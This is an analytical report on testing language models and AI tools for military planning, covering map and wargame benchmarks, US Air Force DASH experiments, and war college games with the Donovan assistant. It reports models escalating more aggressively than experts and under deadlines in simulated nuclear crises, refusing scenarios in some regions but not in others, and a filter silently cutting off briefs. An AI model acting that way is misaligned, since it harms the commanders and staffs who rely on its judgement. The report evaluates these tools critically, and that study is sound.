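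The result is less discouraging for a brigade than it looks. A command post with a generator can run a larger model than a laptop can, and the five-second time limit that the small models nearly always missed suits a crew defending itself against a missile better than a staff with 12 hours to plan.

### Why distance, time and terrain go wrong

In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, a brigade commander complained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Wilcox and Metcalf reported that the models had similar trouble with calculation and geography. Much of this trouble comes from how the models produce an answer.

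Suppose the staff at the river asks how long its reserve battalion needs to reach the northern bridge. The battalion is at grid reference 412 667 and the bridge at 498 731, in units of 100 metres. The bridge is 8.6 kilometres east and 6.4 kilometres north of the battalion, or about 10.7 kilometres away in a straight line, but the road goes around a marsh and is 16 kilometres long. At 20 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle arrives after 48 minutes. The battalion's 100 vehicles drive 50 metres apart in a column about five kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives 15 minutes later, and the correct answer is 63 minutes.

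A language model may not do this calculation. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from those its training makes likely to follow the text so far. It receives the grid references as strings of digits, without a map. If it answers at once instead of writing out the steps, the distance it gives is in effect an estimate. The estimate will probably be about the right size, because the training text contains many sentences about units moving to bridges.

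Terrain adds a search problem, because to find the road the model has to compare routes through a network that the order only partly describes, while accounting for the marsh and the tanks' weight. Any mistake in these steps carries over into the travel time. A model that uses the straight-line distance and leaves out the length of the column will get 32 minutes, about half the true figure. The plan will read just as well with the wrong arrival time for the reserve as with the right one.

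DeepSeek-V3.2's plan for the besieged palace went wrong in a similar way. Each step makes sense as part of a story, but the plan does not fit the ground, the weather and the men available. It noted that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters, then relied on the enemy expecting a helicopter attack. It turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams. It also forbade tank fire at the building next to the hospital, yet told the snipers to shoot at fuel cans on enemy vehicles, and Li and colleagues place some of those vehicles in the courtyard that the two buildings share.

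### What a calculator or map tool changes

A language model can use a software tool for the parts of the problem that have exact answers. The model writes a request containing the start, the destination and the type of vehicle. Ordinary software then searches the road network and returns a distance of 16 kilometres and a time of 48 minutes, which the model puts in the plan. This should remove most of the arithmetic errors. But the model still has to call the tool when it is needed, copy the grid references correctly and account for the length of the column. The map must also be current, or the tool may return a travel time for a route that vehicles can't use.

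*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes MapEval, a 2025 civilian test in which thirty models answered 700 map questions. No model scored above 67 percent, people scored over 20 points higher than every model, and the models did worst on distance, direction and route planning. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), another civilian test, telling models to reason explicitly barely improved accuracy. Giving them both geographic facts and computation tools improved it a lot, but only to 65 percent on questions about measurement and spatial relations, and 50 percent on tasks such as converting between grid systems.

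In *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), small models with a "thinking" mode caught up with larger ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a small model can catch up with a larger one that still makes many mistakes.

Tools have caused their own problems on military material. COA-GPT, the 2024 COA generator whose scoring Gallitelli criticised, ran on GPT-4 Turbo in a simplified simulation. Its developers, Goecks and Waytowich, later helped to build a harder test, described in *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026). A model answers questions about a training operation by opening the order, searching spreadsheets and looking at maps, and it gets ten steps per question. GPT-4o answered 58 percent of 60 questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, answered only 22 percent correctly.

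The ten-step limit explains much of that odd result. According to Palnitkar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used up its steps describing its planned actions and often ran out before it had gathered the evidence. GPT-4o also did better on questions that combined several sources (75 percent) than on those that needed only one (40 percent). Models tended to answer easy-looking questions from memory without opening the files. A map tool would be of little use to a staff if the model used it for a river crossing but guessed a simple road distance.

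In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025, listed by Dakota State University), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues tried to adapt a commercial product to the whole job of planning. Within Palantir's AIP platform, they further trained a model on manuals and other military documents, and had it write battalion COAs for scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. Some plans looked workable, but the system misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent outputs. Its most notable weakness was graphics, a problem that also appeared in the staff-college trial described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026). Officers normally draw a COA on a map, where a route through a marsh is much easier to notice than in three pages of text.

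### Changing the plan halfway through

Most of these tests end after the model produces one plan. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring adaptability. It tested models and about 150 volunteers on questions drawn from a Chinese wargaming platform with over 400,000 recorded games. Its three sets of questions covered reading the situation, predicting the opponent and choosing a strategy.

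The models had the most trouble when the situation required a change of strategy during the game, and even the best reached only 45 percent of expert human performance in those cases. They were also less accurate on longer sequences, scoring 60 to 70 percent on sequences of 50 to 100 steps but 35 to 40 percent on whole campaigns of more than 150 steps. People presumably do worse on long campaigns too, so the figure for changes of strategy, which compares the models with human experts, is better evidence of a weakness specific to the models.

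In Yin and colleagues' results, models trailed the volunteers by more on some other skills than on position, direction and distance, which they say models struggle with. On the relative positions of units, the best model scored 71 percent and the volunteers 80 percent. On questions that required putting the whole situation together, the best model scored 38 percent and the volunteers 86 percent, a gap that better map software would do little to close.

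How well a model appears to do also depends on which people it is compared with. On strategy questions, elite players scored 92, experts 81, GPT-4.1 60 and entry-level volunteers 45. A headquarters short of experienced planners might gain a good deal from such advice, at least until the situation changed, but one full of experts would gain little. However, another language model scored the answers, and an AI grader may miss the same errors that an AI player makes. AI umpires in wargames have the same problem. GPT-4.1 is also now well behind the leading models.

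### The same question, a different answer

A model may also produce a different plan when the question is reworded, or even when the same question is repeated. Most systems choose each token partly at random from the likely ones, and a different word early on can change the rest of the plan. Schroder and colleagues got inconsistent outputs in battalion planning, as Johansson and Riihonen had with Copilot. Developers can reduce the randomness, as Palnitkar and colleagues did, but rewording the question may still change the plan.

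This is a form of brittleness because a change that should not affect the answer changes it greatly. The harm depends on the task. A staff may want three different COAs from three attempts. But if a model omits the scouts' withdrawal over the northern bridge from three lists out of ten, the staff has a problem that asking once will not reveal. Evaluators should therefore repeat each question, reword it, and report how often the critical items appear as well as the average score.

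*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

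Newer models can still behave very differently when a scenario is framed differently. When Payne had three models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Its median level on his escalation scale, where 850 stands for the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 won more often with a deadline, so this isn't brittleness in the ordinary sense. But a staff that had tested the model only without time limits would have been badly wrong about how it would behave under one.

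Models sometimes refuse to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios in WARBENCH. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused those set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Staff can see a refusal, but it would still catch a headquarters unprepared if it had trained with the tool in one region and then deployed to another.

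### What newer models leave out

Faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the college's oral comprehensive examination, and no examiner failed any of them. This is some evidence that such models can discuss strategy competently. However, examiners choose the questions in an oral examination, and a staff officer has to find points that nobody has asked about.

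*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote an analysis of up to 3,000 words. An AI grader checked each analysis against a list of requirements written by planning experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements.

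Across the main group of models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those the planner had to infer. They covered constraints fairly well (72 percent) but if-then decision points poorly (38 percent). A brief that lists every task correctly but doesn't cover what happens if the bridge falls leaves the headquarters exposed to the kind of shock this report is about. Briefs that stayed under the word limit had the same weakness, so the limit doesn't explain it.

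About 60 percent of the missed points were plain omissions. Each brief also contained three to five errors from the experts' list of wrong moves, such as treating an uncertain report as fact. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief on one crisis and four of five on another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message.

These results don't show how far the models are behind people, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison and human staffs miss things too. The grading standard is also somewhat imprecise. When four experienced planners graded the same briefs, their agreement averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, a vendor that may profit from showing that models need improvement, but they have released the documents, the requirements and the graded briefs for others to check.

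Omissions are also hard for a staff to catch because a missing task, unlike a wrong travel time, isn't in the brief for an officer to challenge. To notice that a brief has left out the scouts, someone must have read the division's order, which is part of the work the tool was supposed to save. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often models leave such points out of a brief, but not how often a staff would catch the omission before it reached its own order.

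## Timed comparisons of AI and human planners in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas that timed AI tools and military personnel on the same kinds of planning problem. It called them the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action viable, compared with 48 percent of those that people wrote. DASH provides a comparison with human planners that WARBENCH and MA-Bench lack, but the Air Force has published little about how it arrived at these figures.

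The human planners were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. Their planning is quicker and narrower than a brigade staff's. One of their COAs might move aircraft away from a damaged airfield, or give a bomber the tankers and jammers it needs to reach a target. Each DASH round tested one small part of command. The Air Force treats generating COAs as one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute.

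### How a sprint works

At DASH-1, a two-week sprint in April 2025 spent mostly on writing software, four companies and a military coding team built tools that list a commander's options for attacking, rescuing or resupplying something on the battlefield. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then handled similar ones with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with human error. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain, and a second unaided run at the end would have shown how much.

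DASH-2 followed in July, with six companies and a military team. The task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Developers watched crews do this by hand, then tested their software in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that one crew member described the software's output as a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The final demonstrations compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

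How the evaluators judged quality is much less clear. The DASH-3 figures are for COAs that were "viable and tactically valid", but Henley's official release on that round, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives no criteria for either term. It also omits the number of COAs and judges, and whether the judges knew which COAs came from software. These details could change the result a good deal. If a COA failed for lacking a refuelling time, for example, hurried people would lose points for incomplete paperwork, while software that fills in every field would not. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance and workload at DASH-2, so a fuller account of at least that round should be possible.

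### How much faster?

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH, gave reporters the best-known figures for DASH-2. Human staff produced three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in COAs produced per second. Comparing only the time taken to finish each set, 960 seconds against eight, gives a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, and a battle manager there said the task took about ten minutes without them.

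These figures may well measure different things. Eight seconds can only be the time the software takes to produce its list, before anyone reads it. The sevenfold gain at DASH-1 was for people and software together, which is closer to what a commander would notice. A 2026 experiment suggests a similar gain. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. He was comparing his team with itself a week earlier, so practice may have helped here too. A five- to sevenfold gain is still large and is a better guide for a headquarters than the 400-fold figure.

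### The same accuracy and many more mistakes

Claude also said that some of the software's COAs were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being chosen for a cloudy day. Cloud can hide the heat that such a sensor detects. The mistake is easy to miss because the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is in range. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

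According to the Department of War's more favorable account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as humans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of the recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Both accounts can be true, because software that makes errors at the human rate but offers 30 times as many options, as the release reports, also produces 30 times as many bad options. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

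If the estimate is right, one fault caused at least two thirds of that tool's failures, and a developer who finds such a fault can remove it. Until then, the failures come in clusters. A tool that ignores cloud could work well through a week of clear skies and then recommend one useless strike after another, as quickly as before and with no warning. That is brittleness in the full sense, but it results from an omitted variable and has nothing to do with whether machines can reason abductively.

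### What it costs to check ten plans

If some COAs are unsound, someone has to identify them. The illustrative calculations below use Claude's times for DASH-2 and assume that 70 percent of COAs are sound, whether a human or an AI wrote them, and that one officer takes two minutes to check each.

| Way of working | Drafting | Checking | Total | Sound COAs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff writes three and checks none | 16 min | none | 16 min | 2.1, not identified |
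| Staff writes three and checks them | 16 min | 6 min | 22 min | 2.1 |
| Software writes ten, officer checks all | 8 s | 20 min | about 20 min | 7 |
| Software writes ten, officer stops at the first sound one | 8 s | about 3 min | about 3 min | 1 |

Checking all ten of the software's courses of action (COAs) takes longer than the staff needed to write its three. If the staff also checks its own COAs, the software's total time is only two minutes shorter, despite its 120-fold lead in drafting. The staff does gain more choice, with seven sound COAs instead of two. The software saves a lot of time only if the commander will accept the first COA that works.

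The result depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes two minutes. If checking a COA takes longer than about 2.3 minutes, checking ten from the software is slower than writing and checking three by hand. To catch the problem with the infrared weapon, an officer has to look up its sensor and then the weather forecast, and a full COA contains many such details. Several officers could share the work if the headquarters can spare them.

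Clustered failures change the last row most. Suppose cloud makes all ten COAs invalid on three days out of ten, and all ten are valid on the other seven. Average validity is still 70 percent, but on a cloudy day the officer could spend 20 minutes rejecting every COA, and the staff would then need another 16 to write its own, 36 in all. A sharp officer would see the pattern after two or three rejections, while a tired one might trust the tool and approve the first COA.

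Checking 300 options per problem would take ten hours at two minutes each, so the crew has to rely on the software's ranking. Ohlund says the DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. That ranking helps only if it accounts for whatever the plans left out, and a tool that ignores cloud when it picks weapons will probably also ignore it when it ranks the options.

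In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommends keeping the uses of AI narrow enough that people know roughly what the results should look like. This is sensible advice for choosing a weapon for a familiar target, but it would have helped little at DASH-3, where many of the problems were new to the crews.

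### Why the human crews scored 48 percent

DASH-3 took place in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the task was to build whole COAs. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike, while others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took under a minute, even when it had to consider fuel, timing, routes and risk.

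Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training by giving them one hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most participants knew air operations, and one, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. A real headquarters would try to give such a problem to a specialist.

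Lack of training in other fields had already been a problem at DASH-2. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of sending a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He doubted he had the training to make full use of other services' systems. These gaps make the human score a poor measure of expert planning, but they are also a good reason to use the tools, because a headquarters under attack may not have a space officer to ask.

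The crews were also working with unfamiliar data. Their usual networks and weapons data are classified, and getting new software certified for them might take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations. Breaking Defense points out that the scenario and data were also new to the software. That point is only partly fair, because the developers were building tools for the substitute data, whereas the operators had learned their jobs on different data.

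Everyone received about 20 pages beforehand, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This advantage would carry over to war, although a division order with all its annexes is much longer than 20 pages.

The stress was also deliberate, because Ohlund wanted operators to feel that they had to decide at once. A test without that pressure would have overstated their performance. Stress and inexperience are normal in war, so 48 percent may be a reasonable estimate for a short-handed crew working outside its field, but it is weak evidence of how experienced planners would perform in their own jobs. The release gives no score for the same crews on ordinary air problems, so it is impossible to tell how much the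 unfamiliar problems and the pressure lowered their score.

The result is still evidence, though only modest, against Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that human headquarters gain from disorder. The crews faced novelty, overload and time pressure, and more than half of their COAs failed. However, they were answering set problems for an hour, not working as a headquarters practising mission command. The problems were also not unprecedented in the critics' sense, because the briefing package listed the relevant weapons and their odds.

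The headline also compares software alone with people alone, although the Air Force does not plan to use either alone. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point. The percentage was her impression of those plans' quality, not the share that passed. In practice, an officer would edit the software's draft, so the most useful score would be that of the edited plan, which Henley's release does not give.

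### The best tool against the typical crew

The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent figure is for human performance in general. The release gives no score for the best human crew or the average tool. The published figures are consistent with one crew scoring 75 percent and the typical tool 70, which would make the contest much closer.

Picking the winner after the event also rewards luck. Suppose, for illustration, that six tools are equally good and each gets 80 percent of its COAs right in the long run. If evaluators score 20 COAs from each, some tools will do better than others by chance, and the top scorer will average about 91 percent. With 200 COAs from each, it will average about 84 percent. This is one reason the missing number of COAs matters. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new problems, because luck in the first test does not carry over.

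Luck is unlikely to explain all of the winner's 97 percent score. The company had prepared its data unusually well, so its tool may really have been better, but that preparation also makes it even less typical of the six companies. A headquarters that buys a planning tool because of the DASH-3 results may get one of the others, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

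### Somebody had to clean the data

According to Ohlund, the winning company "had normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text into a form its software could use. Normalising means putting data into one consistent form. If one spreadsheet gives a missile's range in nautical miles and another gives distances to targets in kilometres, a program that compares the two numbers directly may choose the wrong missile. The company's developers fixed such inconsistencies before the software began planning, so the time of under a minute does not include their work.

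The crews had the same briefing package, apparently without this preparation. Clean, consistent tables might have helped them too, especially since they had trouble remembering what they had read. To separate the benefit of the software from that of cleaner data, evaluators would have to give both sides the raw package in some runs and the cleaned one in others.

Data had also caused trouble at DASH-2. Tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. One battle manager saw this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. The companies struggled to combine data sources, and one team asked the Air Force to release the data earlier, when it invites proposals. Cropsey says incompatible data formats are among his toughest problems.

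In a two-week sprint, the developers can reconcile the data by hand. A brigade at a river crossing would receive reports from the division, its own battalions and perhaps an ally, in formats that change whenever a unit joins or leaves. A scout might report the "north crossing" destroyed where the database has "bridge 2", and unless somebody recognizes that these are the same bridge, the database will still list it as open. Even a flawless planning algorithm would then give the headquarters a bad plan within a minute. An evaluation of brittleness should therefore treat whoever cleans the data as part of the system, and include what happens when that person is asleep, dead or two hours behind.

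### Disorder for the crews, clean inputs for the software

DASH subjected the crews to time pressure, overload, unfamiliar problems and substitute data. Time pressure has little effect on software that finishes in under a minute, and the winning tool's developers had already dealt with the substitute data. Only the unfamiliar problems tested the human planners and the software comparably, and the best tool did well on them.

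None of the Air Force's accounts of the 2025 rounds describes false or contradictory reports planted in the data, a cut connection to the tools, or an enemy who exploited patterns in the software's behavior. Contradictory reports did the most damage to the models in WARBENCH, so DASH left out the kind of disorder that is most worrying in tests of models alone. The developers were also close at hand during the rounds, but a brigade whose tool fails at night will not have its programmer there to help.

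Weather comes closest to an exception. The simulation at DASH-3 could not fully represent it, so people imposed its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or that a flight was late. (The military calls this white carding.) A closed airfield resembles the loss of the northern bridge and would have been a good test of recovery if the Air Force had reported how the plans scored before and after, but it reported only overall figures. It is also unclear whether these announced closures would have exposed a tool that failed to account for cloud. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but that does not rule out this error, because a plan to use an infrared weapon in cloud may contain no invented facts.

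The 2026 rounds have moved toward harder conditions. In May, an experiment called MASH linked three tools from different companies, one to propose actions, one to match weapons to them and one to build the course of action. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. The operators had orders to stress-test the software's logic and look for its limits. In early July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still going on and that early trends showed a significant acceleration in decisions, but he gave no viability figures (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

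Another DASH round followed later that month. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that its scenarios changed the rules of engagement in real time, and that new software measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools. Ohlund says the series is moving from simple, reactive scenarios to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Changing the rules partway through a run disrupts the plan and affects the software as much as the crew. The Air Force now appears able to score plans before and after such a change, for crews with and without the tools, but its release on the July round includes no such scores.

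## War college and staff college games with an AI assistant

DASH measured how fast crews and software produced plans. Several military colleges have studied what officers do with a language model's suggestions over hours or days of planning together. The most detailed accounts, from the US Army War College, are mostly unfavourable.

### A week with Donovan

In late May 2025 the War College ran a week-long classified wargame with staff officers from a theater army, the Army headquarters for a region. The officers used Donovan, a generative AI system that Scale AI sells to the military. Barry and Wilcox described the game in the issue paper *Centaur in Training*. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) summarises the faults the game exposed.

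Wilcox and Metcalf's complaints about calculation, geography and memory came from this game. Donovan guessed movement times from its data, and its lack of spatial reasoning made it even less reliable for movement tables, the schedules that keep two units off the same road at the same time. It recalled earlier rounds only if users managed its memory.

Poor recall is easy to miss when models are tested alone, because most such tests end after one answer. In a week-long game, Thursday's plan depends on Tuesday's losses. An assistant that had lost track of the first day might plan a counterattack at the river as if the forward battalion were at full strength, when 40 percent of it was gone. An officer could prevent this by giving the model a running summary, but somebody has to write it, and any mistake in it would carry over into the plan.

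Wilcox and Pfaff conclude that generative AI in its current form is ill-suited to improving senior leaders' thinking at the strategic level. Their short list of faults is limited support for such a broad conclusion. They do not report how far off the guesses were, how often the officers caught them, or whether the staff would have planned better without Donovan. A calculator could have fixed the movement times, although the contract behind the licences did not pay for such improvements. Spatial reasoning may be a more lasting problem, and it is why the brigade commander who complained to Breaking Defense was still keeping AI out of COA development in April 2026.

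### A flawed plan in the Pacific

On 18 July 2025, students on the War College's Theater Army Staff Course played a game about US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, now running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of the results of earlier experiments.

Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the team went ahead with it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that they lacked the resources to carry it out. One of them responded, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game.

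Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring and automation bias. Both may have contributed, but the problem began earlier, when Donovan left out the resource limits and the team did not check for them. Staffs make the same mistake with plans written by people. Nobody had yet noticed any contrary evidence, so automation bias in the strict sense could only have begun later, when the players knew the plan was flawed and one of them still cited the AI.

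Even that remark is ambiguous. The player may have meant that the plan must be fine because Donovan had approved it, or may have been explaining why nobody had checked it. Wilcox and Metcalf took the remark as deference. They do not say how the other players replied.

The slow adjustment matters more because it bears on adaptability. A team that had written its own plan might have known which parts used scarce resources and repaired it sooner, or it might have defended the plan longer out of pride. To find out, the organisers would have needed to compare this team with one that had written a plan with the same flaw itself. Wilcox and Metcalf call the team with Donovan "human-augmented", which suggests that other teams played without Donovan, but they do not report how those teams did.

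They advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI. The Pacific team had to wait, but the delay did not protect it. Waiting helps only if the team uses the time to write something down. For example, a list of available ships, fuel and ammunition would have given the players something to check Donovan's plan against.

### An exercise that left out Taiwan

On 1 July 2025, officers on the Army's basic course for strategists took part in a national security crisis exercise in which they had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They had access to Donovan, an AI assistant. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. The lead facilitator said afterwards that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

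Wilcox and Metcalf present this as a failure of abductive reasoning because, they argue, nothing available to the model pointed to Taiwan. But Taiwan is a poor example of something without precedent. Decades of writing about US-China crises discuss it, and GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included much of that writing. The model could have made the connection by induction alone. A simpler explanation is that the model answered the question the students asked, which was about a cyber-attack.

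Wilcox and Metcalf do not mention anyone asking Donovan what the proposals had left out, though an officer can ask which countries or interests are missing from a paper without knowing the answer. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that no amount of prompting will get unforeseen insights out of a limited model, but they describe no test of this claim. Researchers could easily test it by giving the model the scenario fifty times with the students' original request and fifty times with an added question about omissions, then counting how often Taiwan came up. They should also record Taiwan's place in each list, because few staffs would read as far as the 22nd item of thirty.

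Wilcox and Metcalf could fairly reply that a good colleague doesn't wait to be asked. Asking doesn't always work either, since mission analysis was the models' whole task in MA-Bench and they still included only a third of the points that planners had to infer. The Taiwan exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that an assistant can share its users' blind spot, but weak evidence that it cannot reason abductively.

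Missing options need a different remedy from automation bias. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that in classic automation bias the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. AI-enabled work can also remove options before the commander knows there is a choice. Training officers to question what the system shows them does little to help them notice options it leaves out. In the Taiwan exercise, however, the AI probably did not cause the omission, because the facilitator had seen it as a habit among students.

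The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf mention this only in passing, but it counts against a general tendency to anchor on the machine's first answer. The Pacific team, 17 days later, did have trouble abandoning an opening proposal, perhaps because its fault was harder to see. Officers can readily recognize a policy they think is too aggressive, but a plan that overlooks a shortage of fuel or ships looks much like one that accounts for it.

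### Marines who asked each other instead

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, many officers made little use of the AI tool they were given. The college ran five planning exercises in 2024–25 and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, bases its findings on student surveys and the vendor's usage records.

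Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Chapa and Cantu think this is because mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, or generating new ideas, while later steps sort those ideas into a plan. Other explanations fit equally well. Mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which suits a language model, and it comes early, while a new tool is still interesting. Many students also had little experience with such tools, and their enthusiasm turned to frustration when they could not get useful products. Those who persisted into the later steps reported better answers, but they may have been the students who were already best at using the tool.

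Students were also more eager to use the tool outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, felt less need for the tool and often found its answers redundant. It also had much larger staffs, so students had more colleagues to ask. In general, students with a question turned to one another.

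This makes sense, but it means officers used the tool most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. An artillery officer planning supplies may not notice that a fuel estimate leaves out the engineers. Heavy use in mission analysis adds to the risk, because early errors carry into later planning.

An Army staff-training experiment showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to a June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, AI enabled one officer with no expertise in fires (artillery and air strikes) or intelligence to write high-quality guidance across several fields. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 pages. Other officers would have much more to read, and specialists in each field would have to check that the guidance was as good as it looked.

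Chapa and Cantu want colleges to build AI into the planning process. Teams would use prepared prompts and be required to compare their own analysis with the model's at set points, and a few trained members would coach the rest. Wilcox and Metcalf tell planners to stop using AI whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan. Both approaches have officers do their own analysis and use AI to test it. A February 2026 account in Small Wars Journal of a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College is more enthusiastic about AI as a partner, but it too holds that success depends on careful preparation.

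A staff that writes its own COA before looking at the machine's gets a second opinion, but gives up most of the time savings that made the DASH results attractive. The brigade at the river would probably have time to do this for mission analysis, when it still has most of its 12 hours. After a missile destroys the northern bridge, it might have 20 minutes, and would be tempted to ask the machine for a new plan straight away.

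Talking to colleagues also helps officers catch errors. In the Pacific game, the players discovered the flaw. But a headquarters that lost a third of its people would have fewer colleagues to ask, so its officers might rely more on the model and catch fewer of its mistakes. None of these college accounts describes a game that tested this by removing players, cutting the network or feeding the assistant false reports.

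### How often military people follow bad advice

Controlled experiments provide firmer numbers, though on much simpler tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

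On the easier pictures, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public, and conclude that rejecting good advice is more common than accepting bad advice. The 44.4 percent figure is doubtful. It is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier pictures that cadets saw with AI advice (about 44 percent of 1,180, or roughly 519). The 516 therefore seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right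 from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The low rate of following bad advice is more believable, but it may not carry over to staff planning. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about anchoring on a machine's first draft. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine does not warn them, as happened in the Taiwan exercise.

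Two other results bear on the Pacific game. Cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from an AI (6.5 percent) as when it came from a human analyst (6.1 percent), which suggests that some apparent deference to machines is deference to advice in general. They also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so what the cadets were told about testing did not predict its quality. A vendor's assurances could influence a staff in the same way.

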